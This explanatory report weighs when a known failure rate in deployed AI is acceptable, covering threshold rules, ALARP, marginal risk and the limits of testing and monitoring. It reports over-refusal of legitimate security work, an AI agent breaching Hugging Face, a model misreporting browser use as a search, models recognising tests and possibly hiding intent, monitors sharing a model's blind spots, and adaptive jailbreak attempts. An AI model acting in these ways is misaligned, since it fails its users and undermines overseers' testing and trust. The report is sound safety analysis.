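# When a known failure rate in a deployed AI system is tolerable

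## The arithmetic of accepting a failure rate

Companies release AI systems knowing they will sometimes fail. A chatbot may answer a request it should have refused, an agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision) may delete a file its user wanted, and a filter against dangerous requests may block harmless ones. Testing reveals many of these failures before release, and developers can make most of them rarer by training the model to refuse more, screening its traffic with a second model, restricting what an agent can access, or requiring a person to approve each step. Nearly all such safeguards also block or degrade some legitimate use, so lowering one failure rate usually raises another. Whether it is defensible to release a system with a known failure depends on how often the failure occurs, how much harm it does and to whom, and the drawbacks of adding another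 safeguard.

A *failure rate* is the share of uses, sessions or attempts in which a defined failure occurs. The rate depends on which of these is counted. A filter that lets ten attacks through each day may have a failure rate of 10% per attack and one in a million per request. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with inherent risk, the level before any safeguard. The *risk owner* is the named person or body that decides to accept a residual risk and is accountable for it.

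### Why zero is rarely on offer

Harmful and harmless requests can be worded identically. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to scan a private codebase for common security holes. The user may be testing their own company's software or preparing to break into someone else's. Any fixed policy for that request will therefore be wrong some of the time.

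*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) tested models on 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Models refused legitimate defensive requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and were more likely to refuse when users said they were defending a system. Because the prompts came from sanctioned defence, the results cover wrongly refused defenders but not how many attackers the same refusals would have stopped.

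Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), takes a similar view of physical hazards. Its guide *ALARP "at a glance"* tells inspectors that the only way to eliminate the risk of an activity is to stop the activity, and that some harm will occur even where an employer has done everything the law requires.

Most of the safeguards discussed here are *classifiers*, smaller automated systems that judge whether to stop a request, answer or action. A classifier typically produces a score and blocks anything that scores above its *decision threshold*. A *miss*, or false negative, is a harmful request or action that the safeguard lets through. A *wrongful block*, or false positive, is a legitimate one that it stops or degrades. *Over-refusal* is a model or safeguard's habit of declining what it should serve. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds wrongful blocks.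 The number added depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of harmful cases among everything that passes through the system.

### The threshold rule

Suppose that a request is harmful with probability p. If the operator blocks it, the operator incurs the cost of a wrongful block, C_block, only in the event that the request was legitimate, which has probability 1 − p. If the operator lets it through, the cost is C_miss, with probability p. Blocking is cheaper on average when

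(1 − p) × C_block < p × C_miss

and solving for p gives the rule:

block when p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a more general version of the rule in which correct decisions can also have costs. Only the ratio of the costs affects the decision, so an operator can use the rule without putting a money value on either error. The right action can also be the one that suits the less likely possibility. In Elkan's example, a bank declines a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate.

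Medical statisticians use the same formula. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* calculates that if missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary invasive procedure, the procedure is worth doing when the risk of cancer is above 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* infers the ratio of harms from the threshold. If a man would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer, but not below it, he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. The same inference is useful for AI filters, because a threshold of p implies that one miss is as bad as (1 − p)/p wrongful blocks. An operator that blocks at a 1% probability of harm implicitly treats one miss as being as bad as 99 wrongful blocks.

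In the rule, p is the probability that a request in live traffic is harmful. A classifier's raw score seldom equals that probability, because developers often train classifiers on collections in which harmful examples are far more common than in live traffic. Elkan proved that this can be corrected by multiplying the odds from the score by the odds of the real base rate, then dividing by the odds of the base rate in training. The correction assumes that harmful requests look the same in both settings, and that legitimate requests do too. For example, if a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests gives a request a score of 0.99, the odds that it is harmful are 99 to 1 before correction. If only one live request in 100,000 is harmful, the corrected odds are about 1 to 1,000. The request is almost certainly harmless, though blocking it may still be right if missing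 a harmful request would be bad enough.

The losses from errors also differ between requests. In Elkan's banking example, the loss from approving a fraudulent payment is the size of the payment, so the threshold ought to fall as the amount rises. By the same reasoning, questions about nerve agents and about picking locks should have different thresholds. *A Content-Based Framework* proposes judging cybersecurity requests on five properties, four of which fit the rule fairly closely. How much the answer would contribute to an attack and how dangerous that attack would be together make up most of C_miss. The benefit to defenders is the main part of C_block, and how often legitimate users make the request affects p. The fifth property, technical complexity, affects both C_miss and C_block.

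Developers can also reduce C_block with a *fallback*, which hands a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. A wrongful block then does less harm, which justifies a lower threshold. Any threshold below one half produces a *safety margin*, the set of requests that are probably harmless but that a developer blocks on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through.

### Two filters

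In practice, developers seldom weigh the consequences of individual requests and more often choose between versions of a whole safeguard. Under the same rule, tightening a safeguard is justified only while the additional harm it prevents outweighs the loss of the additional legitimate use it blocks.

(extra harmful requests stopped) × C_miss > (extra legitimate requests stopped) × C_block

A hypothetical service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Filter A catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the legitimate ones. Filter B catches 98% and wrongly blocks 2%.

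| Per day | No filter | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 0 | 90 | 98 |
| Misses | 100 | 10 | 2 |
| Wrongful blocks | 0 | about 40,000 | about 200,000 |
| Wrongful blocks per harmful request stopped, against no filter | – | about 440 | about 2,040 |
| Wrongful blocks per extra harmful request stopped, against the column to the left | – | about 440 | about 20,000 |

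Moving from A to B stops 8 more harmful requests and about 160,000 more legitimate ones. B is better only if one miss does more harm than about 20,000 wrongful blocks. If a wrongful block wastes one minute of a user's time and does no other harm, a developer who chooses B has to believe that the average miss does more harm than the loss of about 333 hours of people's time. That is easy to believe of help with a serious crime, but not of a rude joke.

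The last two rows of the table show where such comparisons commonly go wrong. Suppose the developer considers one miss as bad as 5,000 wrongful blocks. A is then better than B, even though B looks worthwhile compared with no filter, since it wrongly blocks only about 2,040 requests for each harmful one it stops. A provides nearly all of B's benefit with a fifth of the wrongful blocks, and the 8 additional harmful requests that B stops come with four times as many wrongful blocks as the developer would accept. Overall accuracy doesn't help with the choice either. Without a filter, the service serves every attacker but still handles 99.999% of requests correctly, because almost all of them are legitimate.

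The answer also depends on the base rate. If a campaign of attacks raised harmful requests to 10,000 a day, B would stop 800 more of them than A for roughly the same 160,000 wrongful blocks, and the break-even would fall from 20,000 to 200. An increase in attacks can therefore justify a stricter threshold, even if the classifier hasn't changed.

The example overstates the benefit of both filters because it counts every blocked harmful request as a harm prevented. A determined attacker can rephrase and try again, so 8 extra blocks may prevent fewer than 8 harms. The example also treats the 90% and 98% rates as known, but they are estimates from limited testing and monitoring.

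The same reasoning applies to releasing a whole model as to answering a single request. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, defines a loss ratio, the loss from deploying an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay, and shows that a developer should deploy only when the odds that the model is unsafe are at most one over that ratio. If an unsafe release is a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay, the odds must be 1 to 100 or lower.

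### What over-constraint costs

It is easy to set C_block too low, because a user who gives up and leaves generates no incident report. The most obvious part of C_block is the help the user loses, such as code that isn't written or a question that isn't answered. Elkan warns that people often measure forgone benefits against a different baseline from actual losses, and shows that the published cost table for a well-known set of German loan data contains this mistake. A developer who counts the withheld help as a loss for each wrongful block, and also counts the help given as a gain for each served request, has counted the same help twice.

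When a safeguard wrongly blocks defensive work, the harm can be far greater than a lost minute. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, found that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into its internal systems. To reconstruct the attack, its staff had to feed large volumes of the attacker's commands and malicious code to an AI model. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The staff then ran the analysis on their own machines with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone may download and run. Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, argued in Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) that nobody can handle a live incident with tools that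 refuse to examine malicious code.

Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported the same story, but both relied on the company's account. The evidence is therefore one self-reported episode from a firm with a commercial interest in open models. It is good evidence that the problem is real, but it doesn't show how often the problem arises. The company also pointed out that the switch had the advantage of keeping attacker data and stolen credentials within its own environment.

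The same is true in medical work. A nurse on a poisons line who asks what dose of a sedative is lethal is asking the same question as someone planning a death. Refusing to answer does little harm if the nurse can look it up elsewhere, but it may do a great deal if a patient is waiting. An average value of C_block doesn't show how much the harm varies between these cases.

Blocking also drives users to less guarded tools, as Hugging Face's change of model illustrates. This affects both sides of the inequality. Legitimate users who leave take their business with them and lose whatever protection the original service offered. Harmful users who leave may do the same damage with another model, where the first developer can't monitor them.

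Approval fatigue arises when the safeguard is a person. Someone who must confirm dozens of harmless actions a day stops reading the requests and approves them by habit, including the rare one they should have refused. Past some point, more interruptions produce more misses, so the trade-off behind the threshold rule no longer holds.

### Where the rule strains

The rule can stop giving usable answers when the possible harm is catastrophic. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use), observes that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe makes the severity of a failure look infinite. If C_miss is infinite, the threshold drops to zero and, under the rule, the operator should block everything.

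Large finite harms are also a problem for the rule, because it uses averages and a disaster does not average out for the people in it. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which explains how the regulator makes decisions, sets a separate criterion for such events. An accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000 a year. For an accident that kills exactly 50, that limit equals an average of one death per century. An ordinary workplace hazard with the same average would attract little attention, so the regulator gives extra weight to many people dying at once.

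The threshold rule also omits the value of being able to reverse a decision. A developer can loosen an over-strict filter next week, and a company can withdraw a model that it serves from its own computers. But *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that nobody can effectively recall an open-weight model after its release.

Some harms have no agreed weight. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical settings with high uncertainty, partly because it is hard to apply to harms that nobody can quantify. HSE concedes that no generally accepted weights exist for comparing the death of a child with that of an elderly person, or a death from a dreaded disease with one from another cause. This objection is serious, but it weakens a marginal comparison less than a full accounting of costs and benefits. The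 developer in the two-filter example only needs to know whether one miss is worse than 20,000 wrongful blocks, and for many harms the answer is obvious. HSE's guidance on cost-benefit analysis recommends varying the uncertain assumptions to see whether the conclusion changes. If it changes within the plausible range, the arithmetic has not settled the matter and someone has to make a judgement.

The rule also adds up harms and benefits without regard to who receives them. A person whose face appears in a faked sexual image gains nothing from the image generator, however many other people benefit from it. HSE takes consent and benefit into account when setting its limits. The highest annual risk of death it regards as tolerable is one in 1,000 for workers and one in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose the risk in the wider interest of society. Even a very low average risk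 can be unfairly distributed. In the late 1990s the yearly risk of death from domestic gas in Great Britain was about one in 1.5 million, but HSE took enforcement action because part of that risk fell on tenants, many of them young, whose landlords had skipped cheap safety checks.

### Fixed limits

A *risk acceptance criterion* is a rule, fixed in advance, about how much residual risk is acceptable, and in its simplest form it is a number. Ziosi and colleagues cite American aviation, where failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. They also cite the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. A fixed limit protects the person at risk no matter how much others would benefit, and it is harder to bend under commercial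 pressure than a new calculation for each release.

The main objection for AI is that a limit is of little use if nobody can tell whether a system meets it. Kaur proves that, below a calculable rate of harm, no feasible number of test prompts can provide enough evidence of safety to meet a stated standard. The rates that matter for catastrophic misuse may well be that low. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of model performance that trigger extra precautions. Ziosi and colleagues note that these thresholds reflect whether harm is possible but often leave out how likely it is in the world.

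Limits can also be too loose to matter. HSE says its own limits "rarely bite" because they derive from the activities that are hardest to control, and most industries do much better. A developer bound only by a limit has no reason to adopt a cheap improvement once its system's failure rate is below that limit.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law fills that gap with the principle of reducing risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Court of Appeal defined the test in *Edwards v. National Coal Board* in 1949. A mine owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, and could decline a precaution only if the sacrifice was in "gross disproportion" to the risk. HSE stresses that this weights the decision in favour of taking the precaution. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would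 be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

In the threshold rule, ALARP multiplies the harm side by a factor greater than one. HSE's guidance on cost-benefit analysis gives the factors its nuclear inspectors start from: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. These factors weren't designed for AI filters, but in the example, a factor of 10 would require the developer to adopt filter B once a miss was worse than about 2,000 wrongful blocks, rather than 20,000 under an even balance.

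*Clear, Compelling Arguments* recommends ALARP as a way around the problem of infinite severity, since it lets a risk owner deploy when the sacrifice needed to reduce risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. I don't think this solves the problem arithmetically, because no finite sacrifice is disproportionate to an infinite loss. But ALARP is still useful because it focuses on how much the next precaution would achieve, which people can often judge without agreeing on the total risk.

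*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) defended ALARP on different grounds, against the European Commission's draft requirement to reduce the risks of high-risk AI "as far as possible". Taken literally, the phrase would forbid almost any residual risk. The paper argued that in practice a vaguely defined "state of the art" would determine how much risk society bears, whereas courts have long experience judging what is reasonable.

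That experience offers less guidance than it seems to. HSE acknowledges that it has no algorithm for judging gross disproportion and that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on which factors count. Most ALARP decisions avoid this difficulty by relying on established good practice, which a new technology lacks. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025), which applies the principle to machine learning and other complex models in safety-critical engineering, uses quantitative risk assessment instead, which again requires estimates of harm and benefit. The mine owner sacrificed his own money and trouble, but when AI filters over-block, much of the sacrifice falls on users. For a hospital or a team fighting an intrusion, that sacrifice is itself a loss of safety. A presumption in favour of the stricter measure is less obviously cautious when both options carry danger.

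### Marginal risk

The remaining approach compares a system with what already exists. *Marginal risk* is the risk that a release adds over some baseline, while absolute risk is the total. The case for using marginal risk is strongest where the harm predates AI and AI only makes it easier. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open model adds little danger if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible, so withholding it would sacrifice legitimate use while barely reducing risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate marginal risk by first assessing each step of a harmful scenario without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert review, and then estimating how much the models add. Scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no such baseline.

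Marginal risk still has to be measured in absolute units. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks, because heart attacks kill far more people. It also points out that nobody has settled what the baseline should be, which I think is the deeper weakness. The baseline could be the world without AI, the world with today's models, or the world with the models that competitors will probably release next. If developers choose the last of these, each can use the recklessness it expects from others to justify its own. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers use several baselines, including human performance, the company's previous model and rivals' models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that most evaluations still make no systematic comparison with any baseline.

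When each release is compared only with the one before it, risk can accumulate unnoticed. If every new model adds 5% to the risk of its predecessor, each increase looks negligible, but the total more than doubles after fifteen releases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* calls comparison with a developer's own earlier open-weight releases a "slippery slope". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concludes that companies or regulators must set a stable level of tolerable risk before they measure increments against it. This brings back a fixed limit, which is difficult to check, and developers must also know how much of the allowed risk earlier models have already used up.

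## What testing and monitoring can show about a failure rate

A developer needs evidence of a system's failure rate to compare it with a fixed limit or with the break-even point of the threshold rule. That evidence comes mostly from tests before release and from monitoring afterwards. In both cases people examine a small part of what the system does and infer the rest, and when failures are rare, that part often contains none.

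### Tests that find nothing

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use, and a developer runs n independent trials. The chance that every trial comes out clean is (1 − p)^n. A clean run would be a remarkable piece of luck if p were large, so it counts against large values of p. By convention, statisticians rule out any value that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives an upper bound of

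p ≈ 3/n.

Kaur credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who published it in a medical journal in 1983. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. For a service with 10 million uses a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures a day. The system may fail far less often than that, or never, but the developer can't tell which from 3,000 trials. The developer would need 30 million trials without a failure to rule out more than one failure a day with the same confidence.

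Even this bound is often too low, because it assumes that the grader recognises every failure. If the grader misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, but test writers often generate prompts from templates, and a model that handles one variant well tends to handle the others well. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, 3,000 prompts provide about as much information as 880 independent ones.

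The denominator of a failure rate can also cause problems. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 test prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That supports a rate of between 0.33% and 3.09% per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which matters most to users because they receive individual responses.

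A clean result also applies only to the kind of prompt tested. Kaur compared two popular collections of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts scored about 0.18 for textual similarity to one another but only about 0.06 for similarity to the real queries. The real queries came mainly from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show whether the collections resemble real attacks.

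### How many clean tests a release needs

Kaur's framework connects the number of tests to the consequences of a wrong decision. Under the release rule described earlier, the odds that the model is unsafe may be at most 1/L, where L is the loss ratio. Let O_0 be those odds before testing. A test result multiplies them by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that result from an unsafe model divided by its probability from an acceptable one. For a clean run to justify release, its likelihood ratio must therefore be no higher than

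τ = 1/(L·O_0).

If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay, and the developer initially considers the model equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable, τ is 0.01. To justify release, a clean run must therefore be at most 1/100 as likely from an unsafe model as from an acceptable one.

| Harm rate of the unsafe model | Clean tests needed in Kaur's calculation | Clean tests needed if an acceptable model never fails |
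|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 | 46,050 |

The middle column is about twice the last because Kaur assumes that an acceptable model also fails, at half the unsafe rate. In the first row, the developer has to distinguish a model that fails once in 100 uses from one that fails once in 200. A run with no failures is some evidence against both, so separating them takes more tests. If r is the acceptable rate divided by the unsafe rate, the number of tests grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − r). With r at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the first row would require about 4,600 tests.

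Under this assumption, a developer who insisted on a clean run would delay nearly every acceptable model, because a model that fails once in 200 uses has only about a 1% chance of passing 915 tests without a failure. The developer would do better to count the failures and ask which of the two rates explains them better, which Kaur's method allows. For example, a single failure in 520 tests is evidence that the model's rate is 1 in 200 rather than 1 in 100, because a model with the higher rate would have failed about five times.

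The number of tests needed depends far more on the harm rate than on the loss ratio, L. Raising L from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the number, while making the harm 100 times rarer multiplies it by 100. If a developer thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, a clean run on all 520 AdvBench prompts lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 44%.

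Skilled attackers can provide stronger evidence than a long list of fixed prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, and three independent failed campaigns are enough to meet a τ of 0.01. But if a team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, five of its failed campaigns are weaker evidence than one by the first team. These percentages are invented, and developers rarely publish the real ones. To estimate a team's success rate against unsafe models, they would have to run the same campaign against a model they already know is unsafe.

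### What monitoring adds

After release, a developer can examine far more uses than it could afford to simulate, and can correct the failures it finds. The harm that accumulates in the meantime is

failures per day × harm per failure × days until the developer detects and fixes the failure.

Suppose a system fails 100 times a day, and reviewers examine a random 1% of traffic and recognise half of the failures they see. On average, they see one failure a day and detect one every two days, so about 200 failures occur before the first detection. There is about a 5% chance that more than 600 occur first.

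Each failure has a 1 in 200 chance of detection, so a system will fail about 200 times before a failure is detected, however often it fails. If it fails once a day, that would take more than six months. Reviewing 10% of traffic instead of 1% would reduce the number of failures before detection to about 20.

The harm continues after detection. If the developer takes three more days to release a fix, the system fails another 300 times, for a total of 500. Ten times as much review would avoid 180 of these failures, while immediately rolling back to an earlier version would avoid 300. If managers want to see five examples before they act, the system will have failed about 1,000 times by then.

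A monitor that finds no failures has the same limits as a test that finds none. If the service handles 10 million uses a day, the reviewers examine 100,000 of them. One day without a detection is compatible with up to about 600 failures a day. Thirty such days in a row lower that bound to 20, if neither the system nor its use has changed.

Monitoring can therefore justify leaving a known failure in place only when every term in the formula stays small, which requires the failure to be visible. Users usually complain about a deleted file, but they may never notice a wrong figure in a long summary, and someone who gets help with a crime has no reason to report it. If reviewers can't recognise a failure when they see it, the number of days until detection has no limit.

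The harm must also be slow or reversible, so that a correction still makes a difference. A company can restore a wrongly suspended account, but it can't retrieve a private document that an agent has sent to a stranger. Developers should have a fix or rollback ready before release, since the system will keep failing while they build one. Monitoring is much less useful for open-weight models because developers can't recall them.

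Finally, the monitor must not make the same mistakes as the model. In the example, reviewers recognise half of the failures on average. Suppose the reviewer is another AI model, and 20 of the 100 daily failures come from a misunderstanding that both models share. The monitor could miss all 20 and still recognise half of the failures by catching 50 of the other 80. The developer would fix the failures that the monitor caught, but the 20 a day from the shared misunderstanding would continue indefinitely.

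*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after accounting for the overlap expected from their accuracy alone. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) examines how a model judges the same action differently when the context implies that the model itself took it. A second copy of a model is therefore a weak check on the first. User complaints and records of which files an agent changed are less likely to miss the same failures.

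### Why monitoring cannot justify a single irreversible event

Monitoring limits how many times a failure recurs, but the first occurrence does its full harm before anyone can detect it. If one occurrence is unacceptable, a fast response is no reason to accept the risk. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from AI agents, including deleting a live company database and making an irreversible financial transaction. It also points out that with a billion people running agents, a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per run can happen many times.

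The developer then needs evidence before release that the event is rare enough, and ordinary testing can't provide it. Suppose a system is used 10 million times a day and its developer wants at most a 1% chance of such an event in a year. The failure rate would have to be below about one in 365 billion. Demonstrating this under the rule of three would take about a trillion trials with no failures.

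An automated check that stops an action before it takes effect can prevent a failure instead of discovering it afterward. The developer must then show how often the check misses. The developer can also make some failures reversible, for example by keeping database backups where the agent can't reach them, so that a deleted database can be restored.

### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

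Researchers have tried to estimate rare failures with fewer trials. One difficulty is that language models choose their words partly at random, so one prompt can produce thousands of refusals and then a dangerous answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards). When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant model, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

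Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these hidden probabilities to forecast failures that hadn't yet appeared. They estimated the probability that each test prompt would produce the unwanted behaviour, and used the ten highest values to fit a line showing how the highest value grows with the number of prompts. They then extended the line to forecast for a much larger deployment. To test the method on misuse, they generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and checked forecasts from small samples against larger ones. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

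Accuracy to within a factor of ten is enough to distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a thousand, but not to enforce a precise limit. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues used the probability of one specific harmful sentence as a stand-in for all harmful answers. They also assumed that attackers don't adapt and that the mix of prompts stays the same. They suggest applying the method to live traffic too, where a rise in the highest probability could warn a developer before the first failure. Such a warning would be especially useful for irreversible events.

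Angell and colleagues instead used *importance sampling*, which makes the rare event common and then corrects the estimate to account for this. They altered the model's internal activity to produce a less safe version, sampled answers from it, and weighted each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it than the altered model was. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a harm rate near 1 in 10,000, 10 to 20 times fewer than ordinary sampling requires. They also found that harmless rewording could change the rate by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording can be badly wrong for another. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that Llama-3.1-8B would answer harmfully rose from about one in 8 million to 28% under the worst of 25 rewrites.

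Yang and colleagues extended importance sampling to much rarer events by training the less safe version instead of steering it. They tested more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as one in a billion. In the experiments that were easiest to verify, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million. But the models were tiny by current standards, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. The method also estimates the chance of failure only for a fixed prompt, so a developer would still have to combine this estimate with evidence about what users ask.

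Both of these methods need access to the model's weights, which outside auditors of commercial models rarely have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) uses only prompts and responses. Its method finds the prompts that produce the most extreme behaviour, searches near them for worse cases, and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive steps gives the probability of the final event. The researchers estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced extremely long outputs, using as few as 200 queries. But the prompts came from an artificial distribution, and the researchers caution that their figures do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

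Efficient sampling depends on failures having a pattern. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that failures cluster in certain kinds of input, and by concentrating on these it measured error rates of 0.1% to 0.01% with a standard error of about 1% of the rate. Realistic examples of failures are still hard to find. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compared ways of training a model to produce a rare behaviour on demand, and none of the earlier methods beat training on real examples, which a developer may not have for the rarest failures.

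### Replaying real traffic before release

A more direct way to predict failures in use is to give the new model conversations that users have already had. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as disallowed sexual content and deceiving the user about tools. After release, the researchers applied the same graders to real traffic and compared the rates. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

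OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that when the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. This comparison covers only the kinds of disallowed content that both methods tested. The median error in the replay's predicted rates was a factor of 1.5.

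Replay did less well against a simple baseline that assumed rates would not change. For GPT-5.4, the only release for which the researchers recorded their forecasts before seeing the results, replay was more accurate than the baseline in 11 of 20 categories but no better overall. It was most useful when rates changed substantially, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

Williams and colleagues made their worst error in predicting the rate of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. A service that gives 10 million responses a day would therefore have 3,520 cases a day instead of the predicted 170. They attribute most of the error to differences between the replay environment and the live product. They estimate that without these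 differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The problem is greater for agents, because a replayed agent may try to edit files or send messages. Letting an untested model act on live systems would risk the harms the test is meant to prevent. For 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the researchers instead had another model imitate the tools' responses. When they gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code and records of earlier responses, a model asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones did no better than chance.

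Outside auditors usually can't obtain private conversations, so the researchers repeated the experiment with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. In a companion post, OpenAI reported that 95% of the WildChat predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. These results are encouraging for independent auditing, though WildChat may suit OpenAI's models better than its competitors' models.

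OpenAI doesn't expect replay to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Replay is therefore most informative about the relatively common failures that monitoring would also catch, but it can catch them before users encounter them. The estimates also become outdated. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next, although product updates may explain part of this.

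### When trials are not independent

The rule of three and Kaur's sample sizes both treat trials as independent, each with the same chance of failure. A safeguard's failure rate against an attacker who keeps trying can be much higher than its failure rate per attempt. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker succeeds at least once about 60% of the time in 90 attempts and 98% of the time in 400.

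That calculation still assumes that attackers learn nothing from their failures. Real attackers can see which attempts nearly worked and adjust the next one, so their probability of success may rise with each attempt. Even if a system blocks every known attack in a test, that result puts no upper limit on how often new attacks could succeed. *AttriGuard* (2026) tested defences for AI agents and found that several did well against a fixed set of attacks but much worse once the attacker could adapt.

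Adaptation doesn't always help the attacker. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gave an automated attacker ten turns and told it which earlier attempts had worked. In initial experiments, it did no better than ten independent repeats of its first step. Developers therefore have to measure the effect of adaptation for each safeguard and each kind of attacker. They also have to count trials correctly. Kaur counts 100 prompts from one expert as a single trial if each prompt is based on the response to the last. A second trial requires a fresh start, with a different person or random seed and no shared information.

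A failure rate measured in tests may also depend on whether the model recognises that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts of its own behaviour came from tests or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real conversations. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in one. But the researchers also found that, in tests of whether a model pursues hidden goals or cheats on tasks, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use.

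If a model does behave better whenever it detects a test, 3,000 clean trials may show only how it behaves under test, and more trials of the same kind wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about its behaviour in use. Replay reduces this problem, since GPT-5.2 classified replayed conversations as tests about as often as real ones, at 5.1%. But for failures too rare to appear in a replay, developers still depend on artificial tests that the model can recognise. Developers can also detect some kinds of deception only if the model's written reasoning reveals its intent, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intent.

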